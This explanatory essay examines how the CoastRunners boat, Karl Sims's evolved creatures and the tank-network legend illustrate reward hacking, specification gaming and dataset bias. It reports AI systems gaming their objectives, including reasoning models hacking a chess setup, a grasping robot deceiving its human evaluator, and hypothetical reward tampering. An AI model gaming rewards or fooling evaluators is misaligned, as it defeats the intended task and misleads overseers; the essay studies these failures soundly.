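# The stories used to explain AI failures: the CoastRunners boat, evolved creatures and the tank-detecting neural network

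## Three stories and the failures they are used to explain

People who write or teach about artificial intelligence (AI) explain its failures with a small stock of stories. Three recur often: a boat in a video game that circled instead of racing, simulated creatures that exploited faulty physics, and a neural network that was meant to recognise tanks for the army but learned to recognise the weather. Each is a canonical anecdote, a short story of one event that a field repeats as its standard illustration of a concept. The concepts include reward hacking, specification gaming and dataset bias, and a newcomer often hears the story before the definition.

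### The stories as a newcomer hears them

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

The evolved creatures come from work Karl Sims published in 1994. Sims bred virtual animals made of blocks, favouring the fastest. Some grew tall and rigid and fell over, because falling counted as speed. Others exploited errors in the simulated physics and shot through the water by twitching small body parts.

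In the tank story, the US Army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorts every photograph correctly, including ones not used in training, but then does no better than chance on a new set. Someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

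The boat and creature stories come from people who did the work. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects Sims's mishaps along with other first-hand accounts, and Sims is one of the co-authors. People tell the tank story as true, but nobody has found a comparable source for it. Gwern Branwen looked for one over several years, collected the versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and concluded that the event probably never happened.

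### How the systems in the stories learn

The program that steered the boat learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, takes an action, its situation changes, and it receives a score from a rule called the reward function. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that led to high total scores more likely. The designer's goal affects this process only through the reward function. OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go together with finishing the race.

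In simulated evolution, a computer copies a population of candidates with small random changes, and a score called the fitness function determines which ones reproduce more. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a researcher who wants a walking robot might measure how far each candidate walks before it falls, then breed from the ones that got farthest. Sims measured a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds, a measure that doesn't distinguish walking from falling over.

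The network in the tank story is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. Its makers show it photographs labelled as containing a tank or not, and adjust its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Because the network could match the labels by memorising the photographs, its makers train it on one part of the collection, the training set, and keep the rest as a test set. Researchers call it overfitting when a classifier succeeds on the training set but fails on the test set.

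If both sets come from a random split of one collection, this check will miss any accidental pattern in how the pictures were gathered, because the pattern will be present in both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Only a test that differs systematically from the training data can expose such a rule.

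### Wrong objective or misleading data

The boat and the falling creatures did well at the wrong task, while the network in the tank story had the right task but misleading data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes this distinction when it sorts accidents by where in the design process they begin. Sometimes the designer writes down an objective that leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In other cases the objective is correct, but the system goes wrong because the training data are too few or badly chosen, or the model is too simple for the task.

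The phrase about infinite data works as a rough test. More practice at CoastRunners would only have made the boat better at circling, so the cure had to lie in the score. Sims cured the falling by changing the measurement: he gave each creature time to settle at the start of a trial, so that the energy of toppling no longer counted. The tank network would have needed different photographs, with tanks in sunshine and empty forest under cloud, and no change at all in what anyone asked of it. (More photographs of the old sort would have been useless.)

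The swimming creatures fit less neatly, because speed through water was a reasonable goal and the fault was in the code that calculated the motion. Lehman and colleagues classify such cases as "unintended debugging", separately from badly chosen fitness functions. In *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues treat the simulated world as part of the task that the designer specifies, so they count a bug in its physics as a mistake in the specification. Either choice is reasonable, but a speaker who mentions "the evolved creatures" without saying which ones could mean either a badly chosen fitness function or a bug in the simulator.

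The line between objective and data is not always clear. Lehman and colleagues also recount an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted simulated animals to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison happened to alternate, and evolution produced networks that alternated between eating and not eating, regardless of what was in front of them. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but the experimenters fixed it by shuffling the order of the items without changing the objective, so it closely resembles the tank story.

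### The terms and their dates

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The term was in use by June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues made it one of their five research problems. They presented it as a generalisation of wireheading, an older term for an agent that tampers with the source of its own reward. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), which announced the paper the same month, described the problem as gaming the reward function. The literature has used "hacking" and "gaming" almost interchangeably ever since.

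A 2022 conference paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Its illustration is again a cleaning robot. The owner wants the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen clean and values them equally, so the true reward is 1 for each room and the total is the sum over the rooms cleaned. The robot, however, works from a proxy, a stand-in for the true reward. Suppose the proxy is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms:

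- Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.
- Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

The proxy is hackable because it ranks the two plans in the opposite order from the owner. A reward function can also be incomplete without being hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen still overlooks a room, but cleaning one room can never score higher than cleaning two, so it never reverses the owner's order.

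Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term is broader than reward hacking because it also covers simulated evolution, which has a fitness function but no reward. Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (April 2018) collected cases under this name, and the 2020 DeepMind post gave the definition that is now standard. The same post discusses reward tampering, which means raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in its implementation rather than its design. In an extreme case, an AI system could take over the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value.

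Dataset bias is a regularity in the collected data that does not hold in the world where the system will be used. The usual reference is Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). Branwen points out that people who tell the tank story often confuse dataset bias with overfitting. In some versions, the network fails on photographs that the researchers had held back from the original collection, which would be overfitting. In others, it succeeds on those photographs and fails only on pictures from a new source, which illustrates dataset bias.

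In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues proposed "shortcut learning" as a common name for many such failures. It means relying on an easy cue that works on the training data but is not the intended one. The term describes what the trained system does, whereas dataset bias is the flaw in the data that makes the cue available. Geirhos and colleagues list both "dataset bias" and "the tank legend" among earlier labels for work on the problem.

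The term "reward hacking" was in print six months before OpenAI published the boat story on 21 December 2016, and OpenAI's post does not use the phrase. The post describes a misspecified reward function and refers readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei also co-wrote. That paper relied mostly on an imaginary robot to explain the problem. It also cited a few real cases, such as an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. The boat added a real example that anyone could watch on video.

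Other writers soon applied new labels to the boat's behavior. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, cited the OpenAI post as its reference for "reward gaming". Five months later, Krakovna called the boat a classic example of specification gaming. The creature and tank stories came before their labels. Sims's work is more than twenty years older than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had published the tank story by 1992, nineteen years before Torralba and Efros's paper.

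### Illustration, proof and frequency

A story can illustrate a concept, prove that something can happen, or show how often it happens. People switch between these uses without noticing, though each requires very different evidence.

A story can illustrate a failure even if it never happened. Krakovna and colleagues open with King Midas, and *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, explains reward hacking with a hypothetical delivery robot that puts all the mail in the garbage so that none remains undelivered. The tank story can also be used as an illustration, as long as the teller does not present it as history.

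One case is enough to prove that something can happen, as long as the case is real. The boat shows that an ordinary learning method, given an innocent-looking score, can arrive at a strategy that its designers neither wanted nor foresaw. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a research centre at Georgetown University, cites the boat, along with simulated robots that wiggled up walls, as evidence that researchers have repeatedly observed specification gaming. The tank story does not prove that the failure it describes can happen. That failure is still possible, and the network that sorted stars and moons by position is better evidence for it.

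Estimating how common such failures are requires counting the cases where nothing went wrong too. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Because they asked for anecdotes rather than a record of every experiment, the diversity of the collection cannot really show how common such surprises are, though they write that it highlights this. They also remark that a gap between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common surprise in the field. This deserves some weight as the judgement of experienced people, although they did not measure it.

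Torralba and Efros took six collections of photographs then in use, trained a program on each to pick out pictures containing cars, and tested it on its own collection and on the other five. The average score fell from 53.4% on a program's own collection to 27.5% on the others. A single anecdote could not have shown how widely the loss varied, from 7% for a program trained on PASCAL to 73% for one trained on Caltech-101.

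*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) later applied the same approach to specification gaming, instructing several language models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the setup by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

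## The CoastRunners boat that circled instead of racing

Almost everything on record about the boat comes from a short post Clark and Amodei published in December 2016. Later versions changed or dropped some of the post's details, a few of which affect the story's lesson.

### What OpenAI reported

CoastRunners is a web game in which the player steers a boat around a course against other boats. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI ran the game through Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents, and had included it in an internal benchmark, a fixed set of tasks meant to compare how well reinforcement learning systems did on racing games. Clark and Amodei included the game because they assumed that its score would reflect the players' goal.

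In the lagoon, the trained agent timed its circles so that it reached the three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average, it scored 20 percent more than human players.

Clark and Amodei also make the stronger claim that circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally. The 20 percent figure does not establish this, because the human players may have missed targets that a perfect racer would have hit. The post gives no actual scores, so readers cannot check the claim from the post.

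It also omits most of the details another laboratory would need to repeat the work. Clark and Amodei do not name the learning algorithm or say how many agents they trained or whether every run ended in the lagoon. "On average" could refer to many games by one agent or to several agents. They also do not say who the human players were, how much practice they had, or whether anyone had told them to go for points. This last omission considerably weakens the comparison, because if the humans were trying to win a race and hit targets on the way, they were not competing at the task the agent had learned.

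OpenAI has since retired Universe, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiment. Someone with a working copy of the game could still train a new agent on its score, but if that agent raced properly, it would not show that the original report was wrong, since the algorithm and settings might differ. The post does support the claim that an agent trained on this score learned to circle at least once.

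### Why circling can pay more than racing

The post gives no point values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a race takes two minutes and the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each. Suppose also that a boat in the lagoon can circle past three such targets every eight seconds.

- A boat that races and hits every target earns 30 × 100 = 3,000 points.
- A boat that stays in the lagoon completes 120 ÷ 8 = 15 circles and earns 15 × 300 = 4,500 points.

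The result depends on how fast the targets come back. At one circle every ten seconds, the boat earns 3,600 points in the lagoon, 20 percent more than it would by racing. At one every twelve seconds, the two plans tie, and if the targets take any longer to reappear, racing earns more. The length of the game matters too. In a four-minute game, the circling boat would earn 9,000 points, while the racing boat would still have 3,000 because it would have finished the course.

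Rewarding the agent for crossing the finish line would work only if the bonus were large enough. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a handout that accompanies a textbook on value alignment, suggests this reward to students in a discussion question. With the invented numbers, finishing with a bonus of 1,000 points would earn 4,000, still less than the 4,500 from circling, so the bonus has to exceed 1,500. If the agent then learned to circle in six seconds, it would earn 6,000 points in the lagoon, and the bonus would have to exceed 3,000. To choose a safe bonus, a designer has to know the best score available without finishing, and OpenAI's researchers did not know about the lagoon until the agent found it.

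### Rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

Designers often have a good reason to reward an agent before it finishes its task. A boat that steers at random may never reach the finish line, so it would learn nothing from a reward given only there. Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards along the way, but the agent may then get more total reward by collecting those than by reaching the goal.

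In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of extra reward that avoids this risk. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, where a state is a complete description of the situation in the game. A state closer to the goal would normally get a higher potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

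γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives after t steps counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms for s₂ and every later state cancel in the same way. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and a final term that shrinks to zero over a long run. In a game that ends, the designer gets the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started, the extra rewards change the total for every plan by the same amount, and the plan that was best without them is still the best.

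Suppose the potential is the percentage of the course the boat has covered, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The boat earns 10 points for moving from 40 to 50 percent and loses 10 for drifting back to 40. If it goes in a circle, it ends where it began and gains nothing.

The points in CoastRunners don't work this way. In the invented example, after one circuit of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the three targets have reappeared, but the agent has gained 300 points. The points would have the safe form only if the game subtracted 100 points each time a target reappeared.

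Rewards without this form are not always harmful. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any such reward will change the best plan in some possible task, but it may not do so in a particular one. In the example above, the targets would have done no harm if they had taken 15 seconds to reappear.

Potential-based shaping alone would not have fixed the OpenAI experiment either, because the researchers would still have needed to reward finishing the race. Shaping supplements a reward for the real goal, and the agent's score contained no such reward. If OpenAI had converted the target points into potential-based form and added nothing else, racing, circling and sitting still would all have been worth the same.

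### A small version that others can run

A year after the post, researchers at DeepMind built a simplified boat race that anyone could repeat. It is one of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid no larger than ten by ten. The boat is supposed to sail clockwise around a track for 100 steps. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction the arrow points, and it loses 1 point per step under the suite's default rule.

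The researchers also keep a second score, called the performance function, that the agent never sees. In the boat race it measures clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion, so a boat that keeps lapping the track clockwise scores well and one that goes back and forth scores roughly zero. This makes the failure measurable, whereas OpenAI's readers had to judge it from a description and a video.

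The agent can exploit the reward by repeatedly stepping off an arrow tile and back on. This earns 3 points every two steps, or 150 over the whole run, which leaves 50 after the penalty for moving. Sailing properly around the track earns the same amount.

The researchers tried two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. They trained each for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variation in the results. Both algorithms learned to collect a high reward by dithering on the track without completing the race.

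This failure differs from the original in one respect. In CoastRunners, according to OpenAI, circling earned more reward than racing, so the reward pushed the agent away from the finish line. On the grid, the two plans earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer racing. The agents probably settled on dithering because it is easier to learn. It requires the right moves in only two cells, while a lap requires the right move in every cell of the track.

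*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-shaped. This explains why dithering earns points, but it doesn't provide a fix. A full lap also returns the boat to its starting cell, so a potential based only on position would give no points for laps. It would be better to subtract 3 points whenever the boat backs out of an arrow tile, so that dithering earns nothing but laps still earn points.

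The researchers would not count such a patch as a solution, though, because they wanted methods that work across many environments. They also ruled out agents built by someone who had looked at the hidden score, and anyone who adds the penalty for moving backward has already spotted the loophole.

### How the details changed

The best-known later account comes from DeepMind. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the boat "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, and that this reward changed the best policy to going in circles. The explanation of shaping is sound, but the history is misleading, because the game's makers had devised the points for human players and OpenAI adopted them unchanged. The description fits the gridworld boat much better, because DeepMind's researchers wrote its reward themselves. Four of them worked on both publications, and they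 may have been thinking of their own version when they described the original.

This small change gives the story a different lesson. OpenAI took an existing score and assumed that it tracked the goal, so the lesson is to test that assumption, for instance by checking whether a player can get a high score without finishing. This applies to anyone who adopts a ready-made measure, including people who never write a reward function. If OpenAI had designed the reward for hitting targets, the lesson would be how to design intermediate rewards, and potential-based shaping would be the natural advice.

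In *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, Meigs writes that CoastRunners "doesn't require the player to cross the finish line to win". Clark and Amodei do not say this in the OpenAI post. They say that points come from targets and that most humans understand the goal as finishing the race. If a player could win without finishing, the agent would have won and the score would have been a fair measure of winning, which would leave almost no failure to explain. Meigs also says that the engineers spent months teaching systems to play video games, whereas Clark and Amodei give no duration and say only that they had recently started using Universe.

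Other changes are smaller. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* has the boat collecting "powerups", whereas OpenAI described it knocking over targets. The word "powerups" could mislead readers who play racing games, where a power-up usually makes the player faster. Broadview Press correctly attributes the scoring to the game but calls CoastRunners an Atari game. The mistake doesn't affect the lesson, and may have arisen because researchers often used Atari games to test reinforcement learning.

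The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, labels the timing of the boat incident "post-deployment". But the agent was part of an internal experiment, and OpenAI never released it for use. Anyone who used that label to count failures in deployed systems would wrongly include the boat.

Meigs and Broadview Press both keep the crashes, the lagoon and the 20 percent figure, but neither mentions that the game was part of a benchmark for racing. That detail matters a good deal to the most common objection to the story.

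### Did the agent simply play the game well?

CoastRunners awards points, and the agent got more of them than people did, so it is fair to ask what it did wrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* raises the same difficulty about its own test: how could an agent know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than going around the track? The paper acknowledges that the test can seem unfair to anyone who thinks a well-designed agent should pursue exactly the reward it receives.

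Krakovna and colleagues accept part of the objection. They argue that when someone is developing learning algorithms, exploiting a loophole is a good sign, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to achieve its objective. It is a problem for someone who wants the intended result. They attribute the failure to how the task was specified, not to the learning algorithm.

The boat's agent did what its training rewarded, and the mistake was the researchers' choice of measure. Clark and Amodei acknowledged this when they titled their post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* and described the assumption they had made. The boat is still an example of a badly chosen measure even if the agent played well by it.

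OpenAI wanted to compare systems on racing games, and the score was a poor measure for that purpose, even within the game. Anyone who looked only at the results would have concluded that the agent raced 20 percent better than humans, when it had not finished the course. Krakovna and colleagues say that when researchers use games to test algorithms, it is unimportant whether an agent succeeds through a loophole. This holds if the test is only about raising a score, but not for the comparison OpenAI wanted to make.

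A bad measure can also do more harm when the agent is more skilful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. In the invented example, a clumsy agent that needed 15 seconds per circle would earn only 2,400 points in the lagoon and would do better to race, while a more skilful agent could earn more by staying. *AI Safety Gridworlds* adds that a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it. An agent does have an incentive to correct other weaknesses. For example, one that copes badly with unfamiliar conditions will usually earn more if it learns to cope better.

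Amodei made a broader version of this argument six months after the post. According to the blogger jefftk's summary in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he said that intelligence involves predicting, acting and having complex goals, and that most research had gone into the first two. He thought it could become dangerous if prediction and action got far ahead of the ability to specify goals. The summary does not mention CoastRunners, but the boat fits this description because it steered with good timing while pursuing the wrong goal.

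Surprising behavior does not by itself show that a system is faulty. Krakovna and colleagues compare such cases with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and proved pivotal in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. People admired the move because it helped AlphaGo win, which was what its makers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Telling them apart requires knowing what the designer intended, which the score in CoastRunners did not show.

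The three remedies that Clark and Amodei proposed all try to supply this information from somewhere else:

- An agent could imitate human players. Most of them would try to finish the course, so the agent would too.
- People could judge the agent's attempts during training. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling, but they do not report trying it.
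- An agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing is normally the point of a race. It might also infer the wrong thing. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in those games, the agent might treat it as a minor matter where the stakes were higher.

Amodei's group soon worked on the second idea. In the method Amodei described to jefftk, people watch pairs of short video clips and choose the better one. A model learns to predict their choices, so the system needs to ask them only when the prediction is uncertain. Krakovna and colleagues describe a new case of specification gaming from the same research. An agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator mistook this for a grasp.

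## Evolved creatures that exploited simulated physics

OpenAI took the boat's score from a game that other people had written, but Karl Sims wrote both the score and the physics for his creatures. His early versions of both had faults, which he had to fix in different ways. People who retell the story often merge the two faults.

### How Sims bred his creatures

Sims worked at Thinking Machines, which built the Connection Machine, a supercomputer with many processors working in parallel. In his system, each creature grows from a genotype, a network of nodes that the computer can copy and change. Each node describes one block, including its size and the kind of joint that attaches it to its neighbour. The connections between nodes determine which block comes next. A node that connects to itself produces a chain of similar segments, and one that connects twice to the same node produces a pair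 of matching limbs.

The genotype also describes a small controller. Sensors measure joint angles and detect contact with surfaces and, in some runs, the direction of a light. Simple units that Sims called neurons combine these signals by adding, multiplying or comparing them, and some produce a steady rhythm without any input. The controller's outputs act as forces on the joints. Sims made the maximum force at each joint proportional to the largest cross-section of the two blocks it connects, much as a thicker muscle is stronger.

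A run typically began with 300 random genotypes. The computer grew a creature from each one, simulated it for about ten seconds and scored it. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with higher scorers producing more offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors and could test more than 20,000 creatures. Watching every trial would have taken too much patience, so Sims inspected the most successful creatures at the end. A fault in the scoring or the physics could therefore shape a whole run before anyone noticed the fault.

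### Measures that rewarded height

Lehman and colleagues write that Sims had hoped his creatures would evolve clever limbs or snake-like motions to move on land, but his measure of average speed favored tall bodies that toppled over.

A rod standing on one end shows why. If the rod has height h, its centre starts h/2 above the ground. When the rod topples about its foot and lies flat, its centre has moved h/2 sideways. Over a life of ten seconds, its average speed is

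(h/2) ÷ 10 = h/20 metres per second

with h in metres. A two-metre rod scores 0.1 metres per second and a ten-metre rod scores 0.5, so a crawling creature would have to cover five metres to match the taller rod. The fall must finish within the ten seconds, but this hardly limits the height, because a rod four times as tall takes only twice as long to fall.

Falling is also easy to evolve because a single mutation to the size of a block can make a body taller, and even a slightly taller body scores better. Walking requires a body and a controller that suit each other, and a partly evolved gait may score nothing. Rigidity probably helped because a tower with loose joints would crumple instead of swinging its weight sideways. Some creatures also somersaulted. In the rod model, turning once more about the far end would move the centre by another h, which would triple the score.

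Sims let each creature settle before its trial by running the simulation without muscle forces or friction until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. Without friction, nothing pushes a falling body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down. The rod then starts its trial flat on the ground and scores zero.

A longer trial would only have reduced the problem. Over 100 seconds, the rod would score h/200 while a walker would still score its full speed, but a tall enough rod could still win. It is better to give less weight to the start of the trial. Sims did this for swimming, counting speed near the end more heavily so that a creature could not win with one initial push.

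*Genetic Robots*, an account of a home experiment with evolved machines, describes a similar remedy for falling. One design, a sort of pogo stick, began each run well over to the right and covered its distance by toppling to the left. The programmer began to ignore the early part of each run, which in later generations was up to half the distance travelled. The pogo stick lay still during the part that counted, and a walking machine evolved instead. This supports Sims's account by showing how readily the same failure turns up in separate work.

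Falling was also a problem in another of Sims's 1994 systems, in which two creatures competed to control a cube. A tall creature could win by toppling onto it. To prevent this, Sims let the creatures' bodies settle first and started each one behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back. Some still reached the cube by stretching out their arms and falling forward. It is debatable whether that counts as a failure, because the contest was about getting to the cube, and Sims only called falling on it "inelegant".

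Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. If a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, the jumper's peaks at roughly 7.5 + 7 = 14.5 centimetres, so a motionless tower 30 centimetres tall scores higher, at 15.

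Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so a tower that stood still would score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as well as before, which looked like a great success until he watched them. Each consisted of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot upward. A longer pole let the foot swing higher.

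Sims had scored jumping by the height of the creature's lowest part, while Krcah's measure tracked a single block chosen at the start. If Sims meant whichever part is lowest at each moment, his measure would have given Krcah's creature a low score, because its head was near the ground when its foot was in the air. The definitions sound almost the same, and a designer thinking of jumping could easily overlook the difference.

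### Errors in the simulator

A tower of real blocks would also fall over, moving its centre by h/2. The twitching swimmers would not move forward in real water, because their energy came from an error in the simulator.

A simulator calculates positions and velocities at short intervals and estimates what happens in between, a process called numerical integration. The simplest version, Euler's method, assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step. This works for slow motion, but when a limb swings back and forth quickly, the force on it changes a lot within a single step.

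A block on a spring shows how the error adds energy. Springs are a reasonable model here because Sims used spring forces to stop joints from bending too far. Let x be the block's distance from its resting position, v its velocity and Δt the length of a step. The symbol ω (omega) measures how rapidly the block oscillates, and the spring accelerates it by −ω²x. Euler's method calculates the next position and velocity as

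x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

The block's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression gives

(v − ω²xΔt)² + ω²(x + vΔt)² = (v² + ω²x²)(1 + (ωΔt)²)

Multiplying out the squares on the left produces the terms −2ω²xvΔt and +2ω²xvΔt, which cancel. The remaining terms equal the old energy times 1 + (ωΔt)². The energy in the simulation therefore grows at every step, wherever the block is, whereas a real spring without friction would keep the same energy forever.

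If ωΔt is 0.1, each step multiplies the energy by 1.01, and after 100 steps the block has 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the energy it started with. The growth depends heavily on how fast the block moves:

- At a tenth of that speed (ωΔt = 0.01), 100 steps add only about 1 percent.
- At twice that speed (ωΔt = 0.2), 100 steps multiply the energy by about 50.

This fits the behavior that Lehman and colleagues describe. The method worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion, and some swimmers gained speed by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims's limit on force may explain why the parts were small. The larger of two connected blocks set the limit for their joint, so a small block on a big body had a strong joint and very little mass. Halving the small block's length, width and height would cut its mass to an eighth without weakening the joint, so the same force could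 shake it much faster.

The spring is only a model of what happened. Water resistance would have removed some of the extra energy, and nobody has published the step length Sims used at the time. But the calculation does show that Euler's method produces energy in the way the story requires.

In 1994 Sims named a different method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which samples the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step length accordingly. For the same spring with ωΔt at 0.1, a method of this kind changes the energy by roughly one part in a hundred million per step, compared with one part in a hundred for Euler's, so a creature would have gained almost no energy by twitching.

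The two accounts agree if Sims changed methods before he published. Lehman and colleagues say that the simulator "first" used Euler's method, which suggests that he did. But in his 1994 description, Sims mentions neither the earlier method nor the twitching swimmers. He gives only a general warning that bugs, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He seems to be speaking from experience when he adds that this is an amusing way to debug a simulator but not the most practical one.

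The jumpers exploited a separate bug in the collision code. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. A better method of integration would not necessarily have prevented this, so Sims had to patch the collision code as well. After the patches, evolution produced many creatures that moved legitimately, including water snakes and inchworms.

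Nick Cheney and his colleagues later found a more elaborate case while evolving soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution favored robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

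Longer steps make this kind of error worse. A cell moving down at a given speed sinks twice as far if the step is twice as long. If the correcting force acts like a spring, pushing harder the deeper the cell is, a cell that is twice as deep receives four times the energy on its way out.

Sims's swimmers benefited from an error that was the same size for every creature that moved in the same way. In Cheney's simulator, however, the accuracy of the physics depended on a robot's body plan, so selection could favor bodies that made the simulation less accurate. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the formula for the step length.

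Others who tried to follow Sims also struggled with their simulators. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* (2001) lists several later systems and the physics software each used. Taylor and Massey evolved their own swimmers and crawlers with the MathEngine physics engine and, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, had to add many checks because the creatures kept breaking it. Their list also includes work by Lipson and Pollack, who turned evolved crawlers into real robots. Building the machine is the most direct test of whether a creature depends on faulty physics, though a tall tower that falls over would pass because falling doesn't require faulty physics.

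### From conference talk to published record

For years, researchers mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues explain that few reached print because a researcher who finds a bug usually fixes it, reruns the experiment and publishes the second result. They add that journals have little room for surprise, which concerns the experimenter rather than the data. The stories survived as comic relief in talks and in conversations within research groups, where details could easily change or disappear.

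The 2018 collection dealt with this by going to the people involved. The organisers made everyone who wrote a selected submission a co-author of the paper, including Sims, Krcah and Cheney, whose creatures it describes. This is the collection's main strength, because a reader knows who is vouching for each of the 32 stories and could ask them about it.

Lehman and colleagues call the result "fact-checked", but they don't explain what the checking involved. Their description of the method covers the call, the selection and the authorship, but mentions no separate inspection of code or laboratory records. The label probably means that the experimenters approved the accounts of their own work. Their approval should catch mistakes introduced when strangers repeat a story. It gives less protection against mistakes in the experimenters' own memories, and by 2018 the events in Sims's stories were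 at least 24 years old.

Of Sims's three stories, the one about the falling creatures has the most support. Sims described the precaution against falling in 1994, and the 2018 paper links to a video of the behavior. For the twitching swimmers and the self-colliding jumpers, the 1994 record contains only the general warning about bugs, so the details depend on what Sims and his co-authors wrote much later. The spring calculation shows that their explanation of the swimmers is technically sound, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Neither account gives the swimmers' speed or the number of runs they spoiled.

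The organisers described the collection as a set of "greatest hits", and they wanted surprising stories. If two researchers each misremembered an old experiment, one making it duller than it was and the other making it stranger, the stranger version would be more likely to get in. Any errors in the collection therefore probably lean towards the dramatic, even if every contributor was honest.

Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. This is reasonable, but a person can remember being surprised by a result and still misremember its cause. Lehman and colleagues also warn that hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows it, may lead readers to underrate the surprise. The same bias could affect the contributors, who may recall a slow and uncertain search for a bug as a sudden discovery.

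These doubts concern the details more than the central claims. There is evidence beyond anyone's memory from the early 1990s that simulated creatures can score well on speed by falling over. The pogo stick in *Genetic Robots* did much the same thing, and Branwen notes that the researcher David Ha encountered falling creatures again in 2018.

### Paddles and a rounding error

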